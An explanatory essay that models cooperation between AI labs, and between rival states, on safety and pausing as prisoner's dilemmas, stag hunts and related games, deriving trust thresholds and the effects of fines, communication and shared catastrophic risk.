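# How Much Trust AI Labs Need to Cooperate: Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Repeated-Game Models

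## Cooperation between AI labs as a game

A handful of AI labs compete to build the most capable models. They might all be better off if they all worked more carefully. But working carefully takes time and money, and a lab that does so alone may lose ground to its rivals. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has several simple models of this problem. They help clarify what a lab must believe about its rivals before it makes sense to slow down or keep spending on safety.

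By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI labs had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single lab from slowing down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because a joint slowdown could make AI safer, while a lab that slowed down alone might fall behind. Both conditions also fit a stag hunt. Which game applies depends on what a lab would do if it were certain that its rivals would slow down. In a stag hunt it would slow down too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would try to pull ahead.

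### What cooperating has meant

How much trust labs need depends largely on what they would be agreeing to. The least demanding agreement would set a minimum level of safety work. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, say in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company cooperates if it maintains some acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. Two companies that both meet this minimum can still compete in research and in the market.

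Delaying a release usually costs a lab more, because the lab gives up sales and perhaps a head start while it waits for enough evidence that a finished model is safe. Askell and colleagues count a willingness to delay, or even abandon, a project as part of responsible development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

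Slower scaling, or pacing, applies to development and not only to the finished product. In an essay two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that labs keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them behave as their developers intend) and safeguard them, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, giving such evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second step limits the rate of progress and requires the other leading companies in democratic countries to join. The third step extends the effort to authoritarian governments.

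A full pause is the most far-reaching form of cooperation. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for an "immediate pause" on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as ITPro reported in *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development*.

The payoffs differ for each form of cooperation. A lab that keeps its minimum safety standards while its rivals drop theirs loses some staff time and computing power. A lab that stops training for six months while the others carry on may lose its place among the leaders. The gains when every lab cooperates also vary. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that extra time to study today's models would be worthwhile. A lab could therefore, without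 contradiction, keep up its safety work when it has little trust in its rivals but refuse to pause unless it trusts them a great deal.

The loss also depends on how much being first is worth. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage for the first mover and admit that this may be wrong. A company that enters a market later can use the leader's research and has a better idea of what regulators will do.

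### The payoff table

Suppose two labs each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one lab's payoff in each of the four possible outcomes, using illustrative numbers. The other lab's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab cooperates** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Lab defects** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

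The letters are the standard ones, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) for the reward (R), the sucker's payoff (S), the temptation (T) and the punishment (P). A payoff covers everything a lab cares about, weighted by how likely it is, so it can include the chance of a serious accident as well as profit. Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies want only profit, in order to examine a bad case. They say they do not find this assumption plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

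With these numbers, a lab whose rival cooperates gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the rival defects, the lab gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is therefore the lab's dominant choice, meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. The rival has the same payoffs, so both labs defect and get 1 each, although both could have got 3 by cooperating.

Mutual defection is an equilibrium here, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice. A lab that switched to cooperating would see its payoff fall from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either lab could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment on a game of this form for the RAND Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom does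 better by confessing, whatever the other does.

If T falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game becomes a stag hunt. When its rival cooperates, a lab now gets 3 by cooperating and only 2 by defecting. If the rival defects, the lab still does better by defecting, which gets it 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore no longer dominant, and each lab does best by matching its rival. The game has two equilibria: both labs cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each.

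Two further games complete the set, and each needs one more change to a number.

| Game | Payoff ordering | Example (T, R, P, S) | The labs' situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Each lab gains by cutting its safety tests whatever its rival does, though both would rather that both tested |
| Stag hunt | R > T, R > P and P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Each lab would rather test alongside a careful rival than beat it with an untested model, but does not want to be the only one testing |
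| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 3, 4, 0 | Both labs think the danger small and prefer an open race to a careful one |
| Harmony | R > T and S > P | 2, 3, 1, 2 | Accidents cost a lab so much in lawsuits and lost customers that testing pays whatever its rival does |

Deadlock deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a race that is bad for the public need not be bad for the labs. Askell and colleagues note that a race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem for the companies only if they, too, would prefer the safer outcome. If the harm falls mostly on other people, R may be lower than P, and then the labs have nothing to gain from trusting each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a race in which each round, taken alone, is a deadlock, with T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. Only the risk of disaster that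 builds up over the whole race can give the players a reason to prefer mutual safety.

The drug industry is a real example of the Harmony game. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear much more of the cost of a failure.

A fifth possibility is the game of chicken, where T > R and S > P. A lab then does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so the more confident it is that the rival will be cautious, the less inclined it is to be cautious itself.

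A modest change in the estimated payoffs can turn one type of game into another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns rival states rather than labs, gives an example. It argues that cooperation and deterrence would limit the risks of advanced AI, and so raises the value of mutual restraint in its payoff table from 3 to 5. Mutual restraint is then worth more to each side than racing while the other holds back, which makes the game a stag hunt.

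The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse Upon the Origin and the Foundation of the Inequality Among Mankind* (1755). A group of early humans is hunting a deer, and each of them must stay at his post for the hunt to succeed. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases and catches it, and never blames himself for costing his companions the deer. Game theorists have since reduced the group to two hunters and changed the reason for leaving. Rousseau's hunter leaves because he lacks foresight and takes what is near, while the modern hunter thinks ahead and leaves because he doubts that his partner will stay. This is why people also call the game an assurance game or a trust dilemma. A lab could stop cooperating for either reason, but only the second involves trust.

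### Trust as a probability

Askell and colleagues define trust as the probability p that one lab assigns to the other cooperating, though they note that the word has other definitions. If p is 0.7, the lab thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will keep to the agreed level of caution. Trust is one of five factors in their account of when labs cooperate, and the other four are the payoffs. A lab's trust threshold is the lowest p at which cooperating is its best choice.

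In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, a lab's best choice does not depend on p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. In a stag hunt, the best choice does depend on p.

Philosophers would call this a risk-assessment view of trust, on which trusting people means judging that relying on them carries little risk, whatever their motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* contrasts such views with that of Annette Baier, for whom trust is reliance on another person's goodwill. In her view, someone who trusted can feel betrayed when let down, while someone who merely relied, as one relies on an alarm clock, can only feel disappointed.

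The thinner notion of trust is the useful one for the labs' problem, because p depends on more than goodwill. A lab may have a high p because it expects its rival to keep testing for fear of lawsuits, even if it doesn't believe in anyone's good intentions. It may also think the rival means well but still have a low p, because it expects the rival to misjudge how much safety work a new model needs.

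Relying on an enforcer is different from trusting a rival. Suppose a regulator reliably fined any lab that defected, and the fine lowered that lab's payoff by 3 points. In the prisoner's dilemma above, T would fall from 5 to 2 and P from 1 to −2, while R and S stayed at 3 and 0. Cooperating would then be dominant, and the game would be harmony. Each lab would cooperate because it expected to be fined otherwise, whatever it thought of its rival.

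Inspection lies between the two. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would check whether a lab kept its commitments and report incidents, but they could not punish violations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who monitor others closely trust them less, in the ordinary sense of trust. If trust is instead defined as a probability, a good report from an inspector raises it.

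### Simplifications

More than two labs are developing AI, and they choose repeatedly among more than two options. Askell and colleagues list several ways in which their table is too simple. Companies can cooperate to different degrees by spending more or less on safety. A company may defect unintentionally because it did not foresee the effects of its low spending. Its rivals may also be unable to tell whether it is keeping an agreement, especially if the agreement did not clearly define a violation. Askell and colleagues think a single round makes the outlook seem worse than it is, because companies that interact repeatedly have more reason to cooperate.

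The table also gives both labs the same payoffs. Suppose instead that T is 5 for the first lab and 2 for the second. The second lab would prefer to cooperate if the first did. But if it knows the first lab's payoffs, it can work out that the first lab will defect, so it defects as well and gets 1 instead of 0. Both labs end up with 1 instead of the 3 they could have had, even though only the first would gain by defecting against a cooperative rival.

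The models also assume that a company has one mind, and the petition of July 2026 is some evidence against this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), counts 1,224 signatures from employees of the frontier AI companies that were racing. They asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate change of pace. The line between staff and management is not sharp either, since Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way of modelling one person's decision as the outcome of a game among "subagents" with different aims, and suggests that this may suit corporations and governments, whose internal quarrels are often public. If labs work this way, a lab predicting whether its rival will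 keep up its safety work is partly guessing whose view will win inside the rival, and the answer may change when a few people leave.

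## How much trust each game demands when the choice is made once

A lab that has to choose once can use its trust in its rival, p, to compare what cooperating and defecting are worth to it on average. If the lab cooperates, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If it defects, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Askell and colleagues assume that a lab should cooperate when cooperating has the higher average:

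pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

Whether trust can help, and how much of it a lab needs, depends only on the four payoffs in this inequality.

### Why trust cannot solve the prisoner's dilemma

In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If a lab thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, so more trust makes it more attractive. The gain from defecting rises from 1 when the lab is sure its rival will defect to 2 when it is sure its rival will cooperate.

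That last result depends on the numbers. In general, the gain from defecting is

p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)

The gain from defecting is a weighted average of T − R, what a lab gains by taking advantage of a cooperator, and P − S, what it saves by not being the only one to cooperate. If T were 3.5 instead of 5, the gain would fall from 1 to 0.5 as trust rose from 0 to 1, but it would never reach zero. Both T − R and P − S are positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so their weighted average is too, and no value of p makes cooperating the better choice. If the labs are in this game and choose only once, reassuring them about each other gives them no reason to cooperate unless it also changes their payoffs.

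The argument assumes that p stays the same whichever choice the lab makes. Askell and colleagues point out that this changes when companies move in turn. A lab that moves first needs to know how likely its rival is to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Suppose the rival copies the lab's choice with probability m. Cooperating is then worth 3m and defecting is worth 5(1 − m) + m, so cooperating is better once m is above 5/7, or about 71%. But it is hard to see why the rival would copy, because if it has the payoffs in the table and the game ends after its move, it does better by defecting whatever the first lab did. It would need a reason from outside the table, such as expecting to deal with the first lab again.

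### Fines in place of trust

A fine changes the payoffs directly. Its effect depends on the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A regulator that catches one violation in four has to set the fine at 12 to produce an expected fine of 3.

The trust required also depends on which defections the fine covers. Suppose two labs sign a contract that imposes an expected penalty of 3 on a lab that defects while the other cooperates, but no penalty if both defect. T then falls from 5 to 2, which gives the stag hunt of the running example, so each lab still needs some trust in the other before it will cooperate.

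The contract would work better if the penalty were paid to the lab that had kept its word instead of to the state. S would then rise from 0 to 3. A lab that cooperated would get 3 whatever its rival did, and a lab that defected would get at most 2, so cooperating would be dominant and neither lab would need to trust the other.

A regulator that fines every defection can set the fine below the 3 points used in the earlier example. An expected fine of f lowers T to 5 − f and P to 1 − f. Cooperating is then the better reply to a cooperator if f is above 2, and to a defector if f is above 1, so an expected fine above 2 makes cooperating dominant.

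A fine between 1 and 2 instead turns the game into chicken, where each lab does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At a fine of 1.5, for example, T is 3.5 and P is −0.5, and a lab cooperates only if its trust is below one half. A regulator that set its fine a little too low might end up with one careful lab and one careless one.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that sanctions matter. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the American nuclear industry inspects itself, with Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemicals industry. The nuclear scheme generally has the better reputation. They suggest this may be because, unlike Responsible Care, it has an agreement with a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions.

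Liability for accidents works like a fine, but it deters less when the accident could be very large, because a company cannot pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore be too weak in the cases that matter most. Askell and colleagues add that courts may not keep up if AI develops very quickly, and that rules applied before any harm occurs may then work better than penalties afterwards.

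### The trust threshold in a stag hunt

In a stag hunt R is greater than T, so trust can make the difference. (A penalty can bring this about, and so can a shared risk of disaster.) Moving the terms with p to one side of the original inequality gives

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

R − T is what a lab gains by matching a cooperative rival instead of defecting against it. P − S is what it loses by being the only one to cooperate. Cooperating makes sense when the first of these, weighted by the chance that the rival cooperates, outweighs the second, weighted by the chance that it does not. Collecting the terms in p gives

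p[(P − S) + (R − T)] > P − S

Both differences are positive in a stag hunt, so dividing by their sum does not reverse the inequality. The trust threshold is therefore

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

A lab does better by cooperating if its trust is above p* and by defecting if its trust is lower. In the running example, with T = 2, both differences are 1 and the threshold is one half. If T rises to 2.5, R − T shrinks to 0.5 and the threshold rises to two thirds. At T = 2.9, a lab needs to be 91% sure that its rival will cooperate. At T = 3, the threshold reaches 1, and even a lab certain of its rival's cooperation would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Above T = 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and the formula no longer gives a probability.

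The payoff for cooperating alone can matter just as much. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, compare two stag hunts that differ only in this payoff. In both, a player gets 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect and −1 for defecting against a cooperator. A player who cooperates alone loses 1 in the first game and 100 in the second, which raises the threshold from about 33% to about 98%.

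A pause could require much more trust than minimum safety standards. In the stag hunt with T = 2, if a lab gets 0.5 for keeping up the standards alone, its threshold is one third. If it gets −4 for pausing alone, its threshold is five sixths, or 83%. Trust of 50% would then be enough for the standards but not for the pause. These numbers are invented, and a pause would probably also change the other payoffs.

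*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, divides AI safety problems in a similar way. It treats races for more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, whether labs adopt safe practices could depend on how much they trust each other, but trust could not make them hold back on capabilities. However, the division is based on plausible payoffs for such situations, and a particular lab's payoffs may differ.

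A "race to the bottom" on safety could be either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues call such a race a collective action problem, a term they define more broadly than the philosopher Jon Elster, whose definition they adapt. In Elster's version, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues require only that defecting be best given what each party expects the others to do, which is also true in a stag hunt when the labs trust each other too little.

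### Risk dominance

A lab that has no idea what its rival will do might assume a 50% chance that the rival cooperates. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used this idea to develop a way of choosing between equilibria. When both labs have the same payoffs, as they do here, an equilibrium is risk dominant if each lab would choose the action it calls for when the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation is risk dominant when the trust threshold is below one half, and mutual defection is risk dominant when it is above one half.

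The risk-dominant equilibrium can be worse for both labs. With T = 2.5, a lab that gives its rival even odds of cooperating expects 1.5 from cooperating and 1.75 from defecting, so it defects. If both labs reason this way, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating. With T = 2, both choices have an expected payoff of 1.5, so neither equilibrium is risk dominant.

There is a reason to start from even odds, even though labs know a good deal about one another. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) showed that players who are only slightly unsure of the payoffs can end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

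Let the payoff from mutual defection be x, and let the payoff from defecting against a cooperator be x + 1. R and S stay at 3 and 0. At x = 1, this is the stag hunt with T = 2. The threshold is x/2, so a lab needs more trust to cooperate when racing is more attractive. Cooperating is dominant if x is below 0, and defecting is dominant if x is above 2.

Now suppose that each lab has its own estimate of x, with a small error. A lab whose estimate is just under 2 would need almost complete trust to cooperate. But its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is a fair chance that it is above 2, in which case the rival will certainly defect. The lab therefore defects. A lab with a slightly lower estimate can work this out and must allow for a rival that defects at anything just under 2, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower estimates until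 the trust a lab needs has fallen to one half, at x = 1. A similar argument, working upwards from values below 0, shows that labs with estimates under 1 will cooperate.

If x is really 1.2, both labs defect and get 1.2 each instead of 3, even though both may be almost certain that they are in a stag hunt and would both gain from cooperating. They defect because neither can rule out a rival who thinks that the other lab thinks, and so on, that racing is better whatever its opponent does. Van Damme and Carlsson proved the general result for games with two players and two choices, in the limit as the errors shrink to zero.

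Real decision-makers probably don't follow such a long chain of reasoning. Dal Bó and colleagues had students at Brown University play 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. By the last round, 97% of the students cooperated in the game with the lowest trust threshold (24%), but only 9% did in the game with the highest (91%). (They report the "basin of attraction" of cooperating, which is 1 minus the trust threshold.)

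The halfway mark was a much less reliable guide. Only 40% of the students cooperated in the last round of a game with a threshold of 47%, where cooperating was risk dominant, while half the students cooperated in another game with a threshold of 80%. Results also varied widely between groups playing the same game. In one game with a threshold of 43%, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Students cooperated more when they played a single game instead of 16 at once, and cooperation then reached high levels even at a threshold of 62%.

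Players seem to care about both how good the better equilibrium is and how risky it is to aim for it. In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) separated the two considerations experimentally and found that each had its own effect on people's choices. Harsanyi and Selten originally gave priority to the equilibrium that pays everyone more. Harsanyi later decided that risk dominance should be the only test, after the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to cooperate in such a game carries no information.

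### The five factors

The five factors that Askell and colleagues list all follow from the advantage of cooperating over defecting, which is

p(R − T) − (1 − p)(P − S)

The expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting grows if R or S rises, or if T or P falls. In a stag hunt, it also grows as p rises. The table starts from the stag hunt with T = 2, where the threshold is 50%, and changes one payoff at a time by 0.5.

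| Factor | What changes | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | 50% (unchanged, but easier to meet) |
| Shared upside | R rises from 3 to 3.5 | 40% |
| Low exposure | S rises from 0 to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | T falls from 2 to 1.5 | 40% |
| Shared downside | P falls from 1 to 0.5 | 33% |

A footnote in the paper has the directions for S and T the wrong way round, but its main text agrees with the algebra.

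Shared downside is the least intuitive of the five. The worse the outcome when all the labs race, the less each lab loses by being the only one to hold back. A lower P therefore makes cooperation easier to reach, but it also leaves the labs worse off if they fail to cooperate.

Which payoff is most worth changing depends on how much trust there already is. R and T matter only if the rival cooperates, so changes to them are weighted by p, while changes to S and P are weighted by 1 − p. If a lab sees a 20% chance that its rival will cooperate, raising R by 1 adds 0.2 to the advantage of cooperating, while raising S by 1 adds 0.8. When labs distrust each other, protecting a lab that is cautious alone, for example by guaranteeing it some customers while it delays a release, would therefore help more than increasing the rewards of joint success.

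The five factors also affect one another. Askell and colleagues give the example of a close race, in which each lab has more to gain from cutting corners while the other is careful, so T is higher. Each lab can see that its rival has the same incentive, so trust falls as well. Disagreement about the risks has a similar effect. A lab that thinks the danger is small sees less harm in defecting, and a more cautious lab that knows this will expect it to defect.

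They also warn labs against an unwarranted focus on relative gains, or how they do compared with their rivals, at the expense of absolute gains. Suppose each lab subtracts a fraction w of its rival's payoff from its own. In the stag hunt with T = 2, mutual cooperation is then worth 3 − 3w, while defecting against a cooperator is still worth 2 because the cooperator gets 0. Once w is above one third, defecting is better even against a rival that is sure to cooperate, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. This can happen without labs being especially hostile, since each only has to mind a rival's gain about a third as much as it values its own.

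Competition law can also raise the trust that labs need. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern inside the labs that working with competitors on safety could bring antitrust scrutiny. In the model, this risk is an expected fine that lowers R, the payoff from mutual cooperation. Lowering R from 3 to 2.5 raises the threshold from one half to two thirds, and lowering it by more than 1 turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The paper recommends that governments create specific mechanisms through which labs can coordinate. In the model, these could lower the trust that labs need even if no lab became more trustworthy. They would make less difference to precautions that each lab can take without talking to the others.

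### Is a stag hunt easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma?

Askell and colleagues say that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt. The reverse is not true. Raising trust to 60% solves the stag hunt with T = 2 but does nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

The claim holds if the two games differ only in T. At any given level of trust, the advantage of cooperating is then greater in the stag hunt, so a change that makes it positive in the prisoner's dilemma also makes it positive in the stag hunt. Enforcement also requires a smaller fine. In the running examples, an expected fine on every defection must be above 2 to make cooperating dominant in the prisoner's dilemma, but only above 1 in the stag hunt. Smaller fines still reduce the trust needed in the stag hunt, where an expected fine of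 f lowers the threshold to (1 − f)/2. An expected fine of 0.4 lowers it from 50% to 30%.

If the other payoffs differ as well, the claim can fail. In a very mild prisoner's dilemma with T = 3.1, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.9, a lab gains only 0.1 by defecting, whatever its rival does, so an expected fine of 0.2 on every defection makes cooperating dominant. In a harsh stag hunt with T = 2, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −9, a lab facing the same fine still needs 89% trust before it will cooperate, because cooperating alone would leave it with −9.

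The best experimental comparison is in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000), in which students in Barcelona played several stag hunts and a prisoner's dilemma. One of the stag hunts had payoffs of T = 80, R = 90, P = 70 and S = 10. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs, except that T was 120. Before each round, one player in each pair told the other in writing which option they intended to choose. These messages were cheap talk, meaning they were free to send and not binding.

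In this stag hunt, 95% of the messages promised cooperation, and both players cooperated in 88% of the pairs, compared with 13% when the students played without messages. Messages were therefore enough to get most pairs to cooperate, even though the game's threshold was above 80%. They were of almost no use in the prisoner's dilemma, where 79% of the messages promised cooperation but both players cooperated in only 2 of 90 pairs.

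Labs may not do as well as the students did in the stag hunt. Aumann's argument applies whenever T is greater than P, because a player who plans to defect then still wants the other to cooperate, and so has a reason to promise cooperation falsely. Labs are probably in this situation, since a lab that intends to race would rather have a careful rival than another racer.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements were fragile in games of this kind. As Charness reports their figures, players said they would cooperate in 81% of cases but did so in only 42%. When they could not communicate, they cooperated in 19% of cases. In a similar game where a defector had nothing to gain from the other player's cooperation, 77% of choices were cooperative.

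Charness's stag hunts also had T above P, so Aumann's argument cannot by itself explain why messages worked so much better there. One difference is that both players sent messages in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, while only one did in Charness's. When Charness had senders choose their move before writing the message, the results were much closer to those without messages. A lab's assurances may therefore help more if it gives them before settling its plans.

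### What the threshold leaves out

The formula treats cooperation as all or nothing, but a lab can adopt caution in steps, each with its own threshold. Suppose publishing safety test results lowers a lab's payoff by 0.1 if its rival doesn't publish, while withholding them lowers it by 0.4, through lost customers, if its rival does. The lab then does better on average by publishing if the chance that its rival will publish is above 20%. This step would require far less trust than a pause.

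There is little direct evidence on whether intermediate steps help. Dal Bó and colleagues ran versions of two of their stag hunts with three extra options between full cooperation and full defection. Few students used them, and the balance between full cooperation and full defection changed little. But each step had roughly the same threshold as full cooperation, so a student who was unwilling to cooperate fully had little reason to go halfway. The experiment does not show what people would do if the first steps had a lower threshold.

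Unclear agreements are a more serious problem. Suppose that one time in five, a rival that intends to cooperate does something the lab regards as a violation. If q is the probability that the rival intends to cooperate, then p, the probability that it cooperates in the lab's eyes, is only 0.8q. The lab therefore has to be 62.5% sure of its rival's intentions to reach a threshold of one half, and 83% sure to reach a threshold of two thirds. In the earlier example, a pause required p itself to reach 83%, which is impossible here because p cannot exceed 80%. Even a lab that was certain of its rival's good faith would refuse to pause until the two had agreed more precisely on what a pause was.

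## When shared danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

People who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma often have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of this argument about the United States and China. Others apply the same reasoning to labs.

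*Against racing to AGI* finds four premises behind arguments for racing. The first is that developers can build very powerful AI soon. The second is that whoever controls it first will gain an advantage large enough to dominate everyone else. The third is that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets there first. The fourth is that at least one rival is already racing or probably will.

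The decisive-advantage premise puts T above R, because a country can win outright if it races while its rival holds back. The security premise puts P above S, because a country that holds back alone cannot protect itself from its rival. Together, these premises make racing the dominant strategy, so the argument should not need the premise that a rival is racing.

In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Aschenbrenner expected any arms control agreement to be unstable because of "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead. The fear is present in both games, but only a prisoner's dilemma gives each side an incentive to race ahead even when the others cooperate.

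Critics of a pause sometimes argue only from the fear of stopping alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the US alone would give China an enormous advantage. That is a good reason for the US not to stop alone, but it doesn't show that the US would race if China stopped too.

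Hunter Ash, whom the LessWrong post also quotes, argued more directly in 2026 that deterrence fails for advanced AI unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and is deterred from firing because the other side would fire back. With advanced AI, Ash wrote, building and firing are the same act, so a country that waits has nothing to retaliate with.

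### A disaster that also ruins the winner

These arguments give too little weight to what happens if the winner loses control of what it has built. Katja Grace, a researcher who has questioned the arms race comparison for years, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer. The LessWrong post turns this idea into a small model.

Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If the winner of the race keeps control of its system, it gets W and the loser gets −W. With probability q, the winner loses control, and the resulting disaster gives both sides −D. If both build, each is equally likely to win, so W and −W cancel out on average and each side's expected payoff is −qD.

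| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab pauses** | R = 0 | S = −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **Lab races** | T = (1 − q)W − qD | P = −qD |

A lab whose rival pauses will race if T is above 0. It will pause if the expected cost of disaster, qD, is greater than the expected prize, (1 − q)W. The two are equal when

q = W / (W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this crossover and a stag hunt above it. The crossover is at 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50% is right only if disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good.

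When D = 9W, racing against a lab that has paused is worth 0.5W at q = 5%, so a lab is tempted to race. At q = 20%, it is worth −W, so a lab would rather pause if it were sure its rival would too. But if the rival races, pausing is worth −2.6W and racing −1.8W, so the lab still does not want to pause alone.

This answers Ash's comparison with nuclear weapons. The post likens building superintelligence to firing a nuclear weapon rather than making one. In its example, each side gets 0 if neither strikes and −4 if both do. If only one side strikes, it gets −2 because of retaliation, and the other gets −5. That is also a stag hunt, although the deterrent is retaliation in the nuclear case and the danger to the builder from its own system in the case of superintelligence.

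### How much trust the danger makes sufficient

The post concludes that with D = 9W, the chance of disaster has to be only 10% for an agreement to be feasible. It does not work out how much trust such an agreement would take. Putting its payoffs into the general formula for the trust threshold gives P − S = (1 − q)W and R − T = qD − (1 − q)W. These add up to qD, so above the crossover

p* = (1 − q)W / qD

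| Chance of disaster (q) | D = 3W | D = 9W | D = 99W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | 19% |
| 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 9% |
| 15% | Prisoner's dilemma | 63% | 6% |
| 20% | Prisoner's dilemma | 44% | 4% |
| 30% | 78% | 26% | 2% |

When q is just above the crossover, a lab needs to be almost certain that its rival will cooperate before cooperating itself. With D = 9W, q has to reach about 18% before a 50% chance of the rival cooperating is enough. Showing that the race is a stag hunt may therefore do little to stop it.

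A worse defeat raises the trust a lab needs to cooperate. If the loss from defeat is 3W instead of W, with D = 9W and q = 20%, the threshold rises from 44% to 62%. But according to the post, making defeat worse never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab deciding whether to take advantage of a paused rival is in no danger of losing to it.

The model treats cooperation as building nothing, but most labs' proposals don't go that far. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model cooperation as something closer to pacing in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation. One of two countries is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thought in most work. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and if either accelerates, both bear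 an expected cost c.

Suppose that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The competitive gain from accelerating is then 2, because it adds a 25% chance of gaining 8. Abraham and colleagues show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below this gain and a coordination game, here a stag hunt, if c is above it. With their payoffs, the trust threshold is the gain divided by c, or 50% at c = 4.

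The LessWrong model has the same structure, with (1 − q)W as the competitive gain and qD as the expected cost. In both, a lab needs less trust when it gains less from speed or when the danger is greater. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that risks that build up over a race could create conditions for cooperation.

Both results assume that the danger is the same whether one side races or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. It could change a great deal, because a lab whose rival has paused is under less pressure and can be more careful.

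Suppose that D = 9W and the chance of disaster is 20% if both labs race but 5% if only one does. A lab then gains 0.5W by racing against a paused rival, so it would be tempted to race. If the rival races, the lab loses 1.4W by pausing and 1.8W by racing. This is a game of chicken, so a lab has more reason to race when it is more confident that its rival will pause.

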